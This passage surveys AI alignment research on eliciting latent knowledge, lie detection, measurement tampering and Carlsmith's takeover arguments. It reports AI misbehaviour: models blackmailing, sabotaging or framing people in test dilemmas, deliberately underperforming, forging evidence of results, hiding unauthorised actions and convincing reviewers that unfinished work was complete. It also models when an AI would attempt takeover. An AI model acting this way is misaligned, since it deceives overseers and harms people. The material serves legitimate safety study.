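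The experiments only partly confirmed this. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from none to all. CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set, as expected. But they did as well or better with only incorrect solutions, which surprised the team and which they couldn't explain.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. In the malicious ones, an AI agent downloaded and ran dummy malware while pretending to work on an ordinary task. The score was AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which the imbalance couldn't affect because it never uses the hard training set. The probe reached 0.87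 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

Even with a balanced training set, the unsupervised methods did poorly. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, attributes this to salient features such as text length. The dataset may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have done better by recognising that model's style.

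### Questions the model cannot answer

The third challenge was to separate questions that a model can answer from questions that it can't. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what ought to be the case, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect solutions low scores and political claims scores in between. If G is the set of scores for the mathematics and P the set for the politics, they measured relative confidence as

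$$\frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\text{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

where μ stands for the average score. If the mathematics scores have a variance of 1 and the political ones a variance of 0.1 around the same average, the result is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If the political scores are just as spread out, it is 50%. The last term lowers the result for methods that merely sort the examples by subject. With equal variances of 1 and averages 2 apart, the result is 25%.

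Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mostly learned to separate mathematics from politics, while bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those answers are coherent, and a model can easily predict each from the others, which is enough to satisfy mutual predictability.

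This may be the most serious of the three failures for uncheckable questions, because the methods gave political opinions the same kind of score as arithmetic and had no equivalent of "I can't tell".

### How much the new methods helped

The ensembles and the combined methods sometimes did better than the older ones, but no method did well on all three challenges. The tests don't show what better methods could achieve. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which answered without reasoning first and are far weaker than those of late 2026, and they tested neither fine-tuning nor weak-to-strong training. They acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is artificial. They also suggest that roughly guessing the labels and then resampling the examples to balance them might correct for unbalanced data. But a distracting feature could skew the guesses.

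A reader of earlier work by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would patch a method until it passed the existing benchmarks. The reply was that a technique that solved 90% of the problem, including on stress tests built by other people, would be worth using where a 90% solution helps. Such tests require datasets in which somebody knows both the truth and the distraction. One approach is to plant errors in a model, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023).

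Nobody knows in the intended uses either. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If it sorted the systems' actions by some salient feature other than illegality, its reports could still be confident and consistent, and readers might learn of the mistake only after a catastrophe.

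## Recovering the truth from models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers who train a model to make a particular mistake know what the model outputs, what is true and whether the model could answer correctly before the training, so they can score any method meant to recover the right answer. The score is evidence about elicitation only if the model still represents the truth while it gives the wrong answer, which has been hard to establish.

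### Alice and Bob

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for instance, the model accepts a sum for Bob only if its first digit is one too high. Asked whether 41 + 27 = 78, the model answers no for Alice and yes for Bob. On questions about capitals, it accepts the largest city in a region as the capital when the name is Bob.

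The team fitted linear probes to the models' activations on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the true answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either one. The two can differ on Bob's prompts, so testing there shows which one the probe learned.

The team scored the probes by performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from AUROC, which here measures how well a probe ranks true claims above false ones. The floor is the score of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap.

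| Probe | From Alice to Bob | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 81% | 68% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |

Logistic regression is an ordinary classifier fitted to correct labels. On contrast pairs, it receives the activations for both halves. CCS, the consistency method from the previous section, needs hardly any labels, so it could also train directly on Bob's hard questions. Training on them lowered its score from 54% to 15%.

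A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the choice of which layer to probe mattered. Probes on middle layers mostly kept giving the correct answer when the name changed to Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. This would make sense if the model first works out the facts and then converts them into whatever the prompt calls for. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe keeps at least 95% of the best layer's margin over chance on Alice's prompts. If the best AUROC is 0.90, a layer qualifies at 0.88. The rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, but the evidence for it comes from experiments with known answers, in which middle layers had done better.

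The middle layers also seem to represent Bob's mistakes, even when Bob is absent. Probes fitted to Bob's answers did not follow the models' output when the team applied them to Alice's prompts. A probe therefore needs trustworthy labels to pick out the representation of the truth.

### Flagging an untrustworthy answer

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without correcting them. For each question they collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into a list x. From Alice's easy questions they calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the layers' outputs vary together. The anomaly score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

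$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

With a single layer, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also increases when the layers disagree in an unusual way. Suppose two layers' outputs each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both outputs are 1, the distance is about 1.0. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the distance is about 4.5, although neither output is unusual by itself. A model that works out the truth in its middle layers and replaces it in its late ones might produce that kind of disagreement.

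The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. A detector could have picked up on the names, but they can't explain the whole result. Scores were close to perfect on most datasets where the models had learned Bob's mistakes well, and lower, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, on the three where they hadn't, even though the same two names were used in both cases.

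### Sensors that agree falsely

A gap between appearance and truth can arise even when nobody teaches a model two sets of answers. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models only to predict measurements, like the predictor in the vault, and then looked for a sign of whether the measurements were accurate.

One of their four datasets rebuilds the vault as a Python program. A list contains a diamond, and short pieces of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" change the list. Three measurements then record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two measurements. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is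 there.

The training data included 5,000 trusted examples, whose code was too simple to fool the sensors, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all the measurements were positive and the diamond was there. In another 10%, all the measurements were positive but the diamond was gone. The methods had to separate these two groups without labels for either.

The most successful idea overall was to learn from failed tampering. If two sensors indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably tampered with the sensors. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell such cases from trusted ones, then applied it where all the sensors agreed. On the diamond dataset, this and three other methods beat the simple baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how the four methods compared with a probe trained on the correct answers. Its text says that none came close, but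 its summary table shows that all four did.

For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must make a certain profit by a deadline. In some stories, the AI forges the bank's website instead of making the money. GPT-4 also predicted what an auditor would find by looking at the website, phoning the bank and reading the transactions. The failed-tampering probe did best here too, though it was far from perfect. Probes fitted only to the trusted stories did worse than chance, so they tended to rank forged profits above real ones.

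No method helped much on the most realistic dataset, where the measurements are tests of a computer program and the question is whether the program is correct. The model predicted even single test results poorly (an AUROC of 0.77), so it may have contained little knowledge to elicit.

Learning from failed tampering also requires some attempts to fail, and a system that tampers only when it is sure to succeed would provide no failed attempts. Roger and colleagues consider the lack of strong evidence from failed attempts a weakness in two of their own datasets.

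### Whether the model believes otherwise

Mallen and colleagues described their models as untruthful. Later researchers have wanted to detect lies, meaning false statements by a model that believes the opposite. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that testing a deception detector requires unambiguous examples of models being honest and deceptive, and that these are very hard to obtain.

Training a model to say that the sky is green does not guarantee that it is lying when it says so. The model might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex without believing otherwise. In either case, a detector that found no lie would be right, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, examined seven families of published models with hidden behaviours. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be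 hiding. One family derives from the experiment described earlier, in which a model hid its knowledge of the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, the model that supposedly knew its user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The team at the UK's AI Security Institute then trained 13 models whose beliefs were easier to check. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only answers where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. When one model translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly, it reasoned that it should deny this and replied that it had no information about the user's gender. Among models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender, those built on the newer of two base models relied on the intended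 gender 78% of the time on unfamiliar tasks. Models trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models and on models that were only prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
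|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer itself still scored a lie higher than an honest answer three times out of four, but it was almost useless for flagging lies. The researchers had set its threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold didn't suit models trained to lie. A better threshold might have helped, but finding one would require examples already known to be lies.

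A separate language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers caution that they had used the same evidence to choose the lies. Testing lie detectors is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of its answer is already a form of lie detection. Any benchmark of verified lies therefore leaves out those that nobody can detect. The team concludes that detectors can't yet support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% confidence", though they might still be useful alongside other checks.

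### Asking a model whether it lied

Simply asking a model for the truth works better than one might expect. A 2025 Anthropic study tested honesty training and lie detection on 32 deliberately dishonest models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that general honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. In lie detection, models that classified their own statements had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88.

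Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings, comparing a model's neutral and pressured answers as MASK does. In one example, a model playing a family's publicist confirmed a family member's conviction when asked directly, but denied it to a man who had heard about it as a rumour. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" about half the kinds of lie and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than a model without this fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without it.

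Some of the supposed lies may not have been lies. In one setting, examples in the prompt taught the model that a star marks the correct option. It then chose a starred wrong option and justified it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process writing the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. If so, training can't teach the model to report that reason. An AI judge that reviewed the labels changed about a quarter of them.

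Probes have also performed poorly on new kinds of lie. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that each of five linear probes gave significantly reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many lie-detecting probes failed on true and false statements from someone pretending to be dishonest, a role in which false statements are expected.

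In the contest, a judge model could use its own knowledge as a stand-in for what the suspect knew. If only the suspect can answer a question, no such judge is available.

### Facts that models withhold

Researchers can also study falsehoods that they didn't plant. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they contain the information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on 12 such subjects, along with more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers should contain.

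One effective method puts the question in a document that contrasts a censored "Chinese AI" with an "Unbiased AI", and has the model continue the text as the "Unbiased AI". Another fills the prompt with 16 ordinary questions and truthful answers. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, training on honest answers to unrelated questions worked best. Over ten attempts per question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts and the retrained one 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the model. No method eliminated all false answers.

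The models were also good at judging their own falsehoods when they believed another model had written them, and did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that had supplied the facts. Asking the models to confess was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

It is less clear that the training made the models honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that training on ordinary chat also helped, as did filling the prompt with ordinary chat, so some of the gain may come from disrupting the censorship. *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are* describes a control in which a model was trained on examples with either true or false final answers, then tested on the same censorship questions, among others. The model changed in the same way in both cases. Why a method works may not matter to an auditor who only wants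 the missing facts, but it matters to anyone hoping to use the method on a different kind of falsehood.

Models also invent answers to mathematics problems that have none. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested seven models on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants with missing or contradictory information. They trained a solvability probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and a behaviour probe to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. The AUROC was 0.66 to 0.87 for the solvability probe and 0.83 to 0.94 for the behaviour probe. When a model invented a solution instead of declining, the behaviour probe's output changed more than the solvability probe's. Warning Gemma 4 that a problem might be unsolvable reversed only the behaviour probe's prediction in 34.6% of cases and only the solvability probe's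 in 6.6%. This suggests that the warning mostly changed what the model would say. Where the solvability probe reached only 0.66, though, the model may often have failed to distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

### From planted errors to uncheckable questions

In most of these experiments, the model learned the facts first and the false answers later. Mallen and colleagues changed their models as little as they could, using a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Probes fitted to the correct answers then did almost as well on Bob's prompts as on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). When the team retrained all the parameters instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap in the hardest test, down from 76%. Censorship training likewise comes after a model has learned about the events it must not discuss. The experiments therefore show that a model can retain the truth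 after later training to say something else, and that fairly simple methods can often recover it.

Facts about Tiananmen Square appear in the training text in ordinary sentences, but the answer to a question no human has answered does not. A model may not represent such an answer at all, or may represent it in a form that a probe trained on human labels can't read. One of the planetary models discussed earlier, for example, predicted orbits almost perfectly but contained no clean law of gravity.

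A quirky model also has two modes, with the prompt indicating which is active, whereas a human simulator would have only one. Suppose a model has learned to answer medical questions as a well-read doctor of the 1970s would. It is right about appendicitis and wrong about ulcers, and it arrives at both answers in the same way. An anomaly detector trained on the appendicitis questions would not flag the ulcer questions. A probe trained on the appendicitis questions could track the doctor's opinion instead of the truth and still fit its labels perfectly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge this case but did not test it. They suggest training models on human preferences, with no cue in the prompt about which labels are unreliable, and then checking whether a probe can catch the labelling errors that the model reproduces.

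A model may also have no settled answer to find. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, asked 16 models the same questions in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages, and measured how much the internal representation of each question changed. Qwen2.5-7B was right 83.8% of the time on new versions of questions it had first answered correctly if the representation was stable, and 66.3% if it wasn't. Larger models were not consistently more stable. If a model's answer depends on the wording even for known facts, a probe may find a different "belief" each time.

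An imperfect probe is still useful if its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose the model and the probe are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of each other. They will agree on 82% of questions, and only about 1.2% of those shared answers will be wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on everything and still be wrong 10% of the time. Researchers can measure how much the mistakes overlap on Bob's prompts because they wrote Bob's mistakes. On questions they can't check, they would see only how often the model and the probe agree.

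## Refusing dangerous actions and reasoning well about philosophical questions

A model that is wrong about the cause of stomach ulcers can still refuse to poison a patient. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues that preventing an AI catastrophe depends mostly on refusals of this kind, which require less of a model than perfect values would. He also thinks advanced AI systems will have to apply human concepts such as honesty and manipulation to situations that no human understands, where it isn't obvious what would make an answer correct. Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025), but his essays give only his own views.

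### The first real opportunity

Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI a genuine chance of succeeding at "rogue" behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or taking control from people. Developers can't safely test how an AI responds to such a chance, because a failed test might itself be catastrophic. They have to train and test the AI where rogue behaviour can't succeed, and it must then refuse to go rogue the first time it could succeed. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025).

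Running more tests doesn't establish that a model would refuse a dangerous action that had a real chance of succeeding. If a model refuses in all of 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.03%. But the action has no real chance of succeeding in any of the tests, and the model might behave differently when it does.

Carlsmith divides the task into four steps.

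1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and judge accurately whether it does.
2. Make sure it isn't faking, that is, behaving well to mislead its developers about what it will do later.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over between different safe inputs, until developers can justifiably predict that it will follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it actually meets.
4. Write instructions that rule out rogue behaviour on those inputs.

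He expects the last step to be the easiest and doesn't claim to have a solution for the other three.

Getting an AI to use its full abilities is a separate problem from making it safe. A model that never tries to seize power but does careless research is safe in Carlsmith's sense, even if it could do much better. He gives safety priority because people couldn't reverse a successful takeover. The worst actions are also easy to classify, since an AI doesn't need a subtle theory of ethics to recognise that killing everyone is forbidden. When it is unsure about something less drastic, it can often ask.

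### Unfamiliar motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with current methods would be a disaster. Carlsmith reconstructs their argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* as follows. Training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward. The world that would best satisfy those drives is worthless to people. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so it would.

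Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favoured people who had children but gave them a desire for sex and rich food instead of a desire to spread their genes. Contraception later let people have sex without having children. The argument builds on an older claim that human values are fragile, so that optimising hard for slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything people care about. For example, an AI that values happiness but not variety would make people happier if it had a little power, but with enough power it might fill the universe with copies of one happy moment. Yudkowsky has said that current methods are unlikely to get an AI's values even that close to human ones.

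Carlsmith accepts the point about fragility for a "sovereign", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that people leave to optimise the long-term future without correction. But he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one, because even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over the world to improve it. He wants AI that follows instructions and lets people correct it or shut it down, which researchers call corrigibility. This requires the AI to reject opportunities to take control, however good or bad its favourite world would be. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider corrigibility a better near-term goal, but they expect attempts at it to fail.

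A corrigible AI could rely on rules about actions instead of goals about outcomes. An AI with the goal of reducing lies might lie once to prevent five later lies. An AI with a rule against lying checks only whether the action it is considering is a lie, and refuses if it is.

Suppose an AI has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Carlsmith argues that this AI may still behave honestly wherever it matters. Two honest people can also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't conclude that one of them will commit fraud. Image classifiers don't recognise cats the way people do, and specially altered pictures can fool them, but they usually classify new photographs of cats correctly. Unfamiliar motives do make an AI harder to predict, which is a real drawback, but showing that it will sometimes behave strangely isn't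 enough to show that it will seize power.

### When an AI searches for exceptions

A slightly wrong concept is less dangerous in a rule than in a goal, because an AI doesn't normally try to maximise its compliance with a rule. Similarly, recognising an unusual cat is easier than drawing the most catlike image possible. But an AI might have a reason to search for gaps in its rules.

Suppose its concept of a forbidden plan misses one forbidden plan in 1,000. If the AI happens to consider one such plan, there is a 0.1% chance that its rules allow it. If it searches through 10,000 of them for one that its rules allow, and the errors are independent, it will almost certainly succeed:

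$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. An AI asked to pursue a long-term goal, such as making as much money as possible over ten years, has a reason to search this way because power helps with nearly any such goal.

Carlsmith replies that having a reason to take over isn't the same as deciding to do so. He considers four parts of an AI's motivation, which a simple inequality can combine. The AI attempts a takeover if

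$$pG - (1-p)F - I > S$$

where p is the chance of success, G is how much the AI wants the power (its ambition), F is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, I is its inhibition against the methods involved, and S is its satisfaction with the best permitted option. Let G = 100, F = 50 and S = 10. If p is 0.3, the left side is −5 before subtracting any inhibition, so the AI declines even if it has no scruples. If p is 0.9, the left side is 85 without inhibition, so only an inhibition of at least 75 will stop it. An inhibition of 80 against lying would be enough. But if another plan involves no lies and has a 50% chance of success, the left side is 25 and the AI goes ahead.

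An AI obsessed with never telling a lie may be too cautious to say anything useful, so developers shouldn't raise the inhibition without limit. They can also lower p by restricting what the AI can do. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest when takeover is nearly certain to succeed by many different routes, since one of them probably won't trigger any of the AI's inhibitions. Carlsmith's is strongest for AI of intermediate ability, when developers have blocked most of the routes. He agrees that relying on a superintelligence with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, and wants to use earlier systems to find an alternative.

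Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Carlsmith about how unfamiliar the dangerous inputs will be. They expect a superintelligent AI to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, because it has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could increase an AI's abilities only in settings where it has no options to go rogue, then test it at its new level before releasing it. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. A dangerous input might then be an ordinary task that nobody checked and that the AI couldn't tell apart from the sampled ones.

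Carlsmith is also hopeful because, if an AI pursues money only because somebody told it to, a flaw in its concept of following instructions might weaken its pursuit of money as well as its restraint. The AI would then become less useful instead of more dangerous. A reader of the essay doubted that training would work this way, and expected training on hard tasks to teach an AI to steer towards results, with the rules as an outer shell that a sufficiently clever system would get around. The reader also rejected the comparison with image classifiers, because an AI that wants only reward would behave well while people could control it, so its good record wouldn't predict its behaviour once they couldn't.

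### Extending human concepts

Other dangerous actions are harder to classify than killing people. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes philosophy as, among other things, a way of deciding how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers propose a general principle, compare it with their judgements about particular cases, and revise one or the other until the two fit together, a state they call reflective equilibrium. Extending a concept from familiar cases to an unfamiliar one is like generalising from training data to an input after a distribution shift.

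Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is plainly manipulative, but it is much harder to say when emotional rhetoric is manipulative. A highly capable AI might predict how a person will respond to every possible wording of a question. If the person would answer yes to one wording and no to another, the AI can't settle the matter by asking them which wording is fair, because it would have to choose a wording for that question too. Other cases might be too complicated to explain at all. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of people by AI would be an existential catastrophe, so even safety depends on applying the concept of manipulation correctly to new cases.

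Most philosophical mistakes are far less serious. People can be wrong about whether a hot dog is a sandwich without lasting harm. The features that make a case borderline can also make it matter less. For example, someone who values life doesn't need to worry much about whether a self-replicating pattern on a computer grid is alive.

Carlsmith would therefore postpone many of the hard questions. Developers would first build AI that doesn't go rogue, then use it to help work out what those questions require. He worries that dealing with manipulation can't be postponed, because the AI systems helping with this research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

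### What makes such an answer correct

Whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable depends partly on facts, such as how much the pigs suffer. But people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the experiments. Carlsmith leaves open whether there is an objectively correct way to settle such questions, but suspects that for at least some of them there isn't. The right answer might be the one that people would endorse on reflection, using ways of reasoning particular to humans. He calls this kind of reasoning "human-like philosophy" to avoid assuming that every intelligent being would converge on it.

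If he is right, correctness depends partly on what people think, which changes the contrast between a direct translator and a human simulator. A model that predicts what its evaluators believe now can still be wrong, because people who see nothing wrong with eating meat may change their minds after thinking about it. But a model that accurately predicts what they would conclude after careful reflection would give the correct answer to the moral question. Whether pigs suffer is a separate factual matter, on which even careful people can be mistaken.

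This definition doesn't make the answers easy to check. Reflection could take years, and its result might depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. If one order leads them to ban the experiments and another to allow them, and they would stand by either conclusion, there may be no single correct answer. Different people might also reach different conclusions, so somebody has to decide whose reflection counts.

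An AI could also make its own answer count as correct by influencing how people reflect. To rule this out, people need to know which influences are manipulative, but manipulation is one of the concepts they hoped to clarify by reflecting.

Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy, and thinks the main difficulty is getting it to actually reason that way. This resembles the gap between the information a model has and the answers it gives, except that here the information is about how people reason. Feedback is also scarcer than in other fields that are hard to check. Developers can score short-term forecasts to learn which forecasting methods to trust over longer periods, but no later event settles a question in ethics, and even a consensus among philosophers might be mistaken.

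His suggestions include training models on good examples of philosophical reasoning in practical situations, and using AI assistants to help people judge arguments they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could also let models reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and see what they conclude. Training on cases that good philosophers can judge is a form of easy-to-hard generalisation, but without the hidden answer key that researchers had for their physics exams.

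### How far trained good conduct spreads

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether training in good conduct carries over to unfamiliar situations, the subject of Carlsmith's third step. The experiments measured what models did, not whether their answers were true.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. They tested each copy on three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and averaged how often it misbehaved. The amount of training text is given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

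| Added training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

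The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, even though it resembled the test much less and contained about a twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct was 19%.

Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in a separate, broader set of automated audits, but the model trained on advice did better in those audits. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test could have mistaken a narrow fix for a general one. Kutasov and colleagues report that this happened to some extent with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from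 its training.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Models trained on such documents also kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning. However, the models gave different answers about what "Claude" believed and what they themselves believed, so they had not fully adopted the character. The researchers also say they can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they didn't test.

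Two models trained on the same examples of good conduct can end up with different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Model Spec Midtraining* when they first trained the models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave.

OpenAI had less success with a related method, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). It trained three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. The first trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs choose well and explain why. The second trained on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and the third skipped this stage. OpenAI then trained all three on reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

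On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on documents about good choices scored highest and the model trained on documents about bad choices scored lowest. On most conversation tests, these two models scored about equally, and at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the bad-choices model scored higher than the good-choices model. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

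OpenAI suggests that stories about misconduct might make it easier for later training to teach a model what to avoid. The two companies' results are compatible, because Anthropic used different documents and then trained its models in ordinary conversation and, in some runs, in harmless behaviour. But the fictional AIs in OpenAI's documents also explained their choices, so including reasons in the training text isn't always enough.

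Fixes for specific faults can generalise further. Chen and colleagues report that their automated researchers' best fixes for faults such as deception also worked in conversational audits and on larger models. Shaping a model's whole character has been less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

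Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder for developers to rule out faking, the second of Carlsmith's steps. In 2025 Carlsmith took some comfort from how well chatbots followed instructions in new situations, and criticised pessimists for learning from bad behaviour but not from good. By his own standard, the later incidents should make people somewhat less confident.

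Some bad behaviour also interferes with the accurate evaluation that his first step requires. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that convinced reviewers that unfinished work was complete. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating.

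## Automated safety research by AIs that are not scheming but can be wrong

An AI system that would never try to seize power can still contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sincerely giving the wrong answer when people ask whether its successor is safe to release. Carlsmith could put safety before correctness because an AI doesn't need perfect judgement to refuse an obviously forbidden action. The two can't be separated this way when AI systems do the safety research, because safety then depends on whether the research is right.

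Developers have a reason to try automated safety research anyway. In Christiano's view, as Patel summarises it, better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) should help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to make a superintelligence do what people ask. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such a plan could fail even if none of the systems has a hidden aim. One of the colleagues, Geoffrey Irving, earlier worked on the smooth prior.

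### Each generation assesses the next

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Human researchers and many copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, so an agent that occasionally cheats on a test isn't necessarily a schemer. If that probability is high enough, the company releases Agent N+1, which joins the team that assesses Agent N+2.

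The plan needs an Agent 0 that isn't scheming, and steps small enough for each agent to handle the next. The assessments also have to be calibrated, so that if a company releases agents assessed as 98% likely to be safe, about 2 in 100 of them turn out to be scheming. Even with perfect calibration and independent errors, a chain of ten such releases has about an 18% chance of including at least one schemer.

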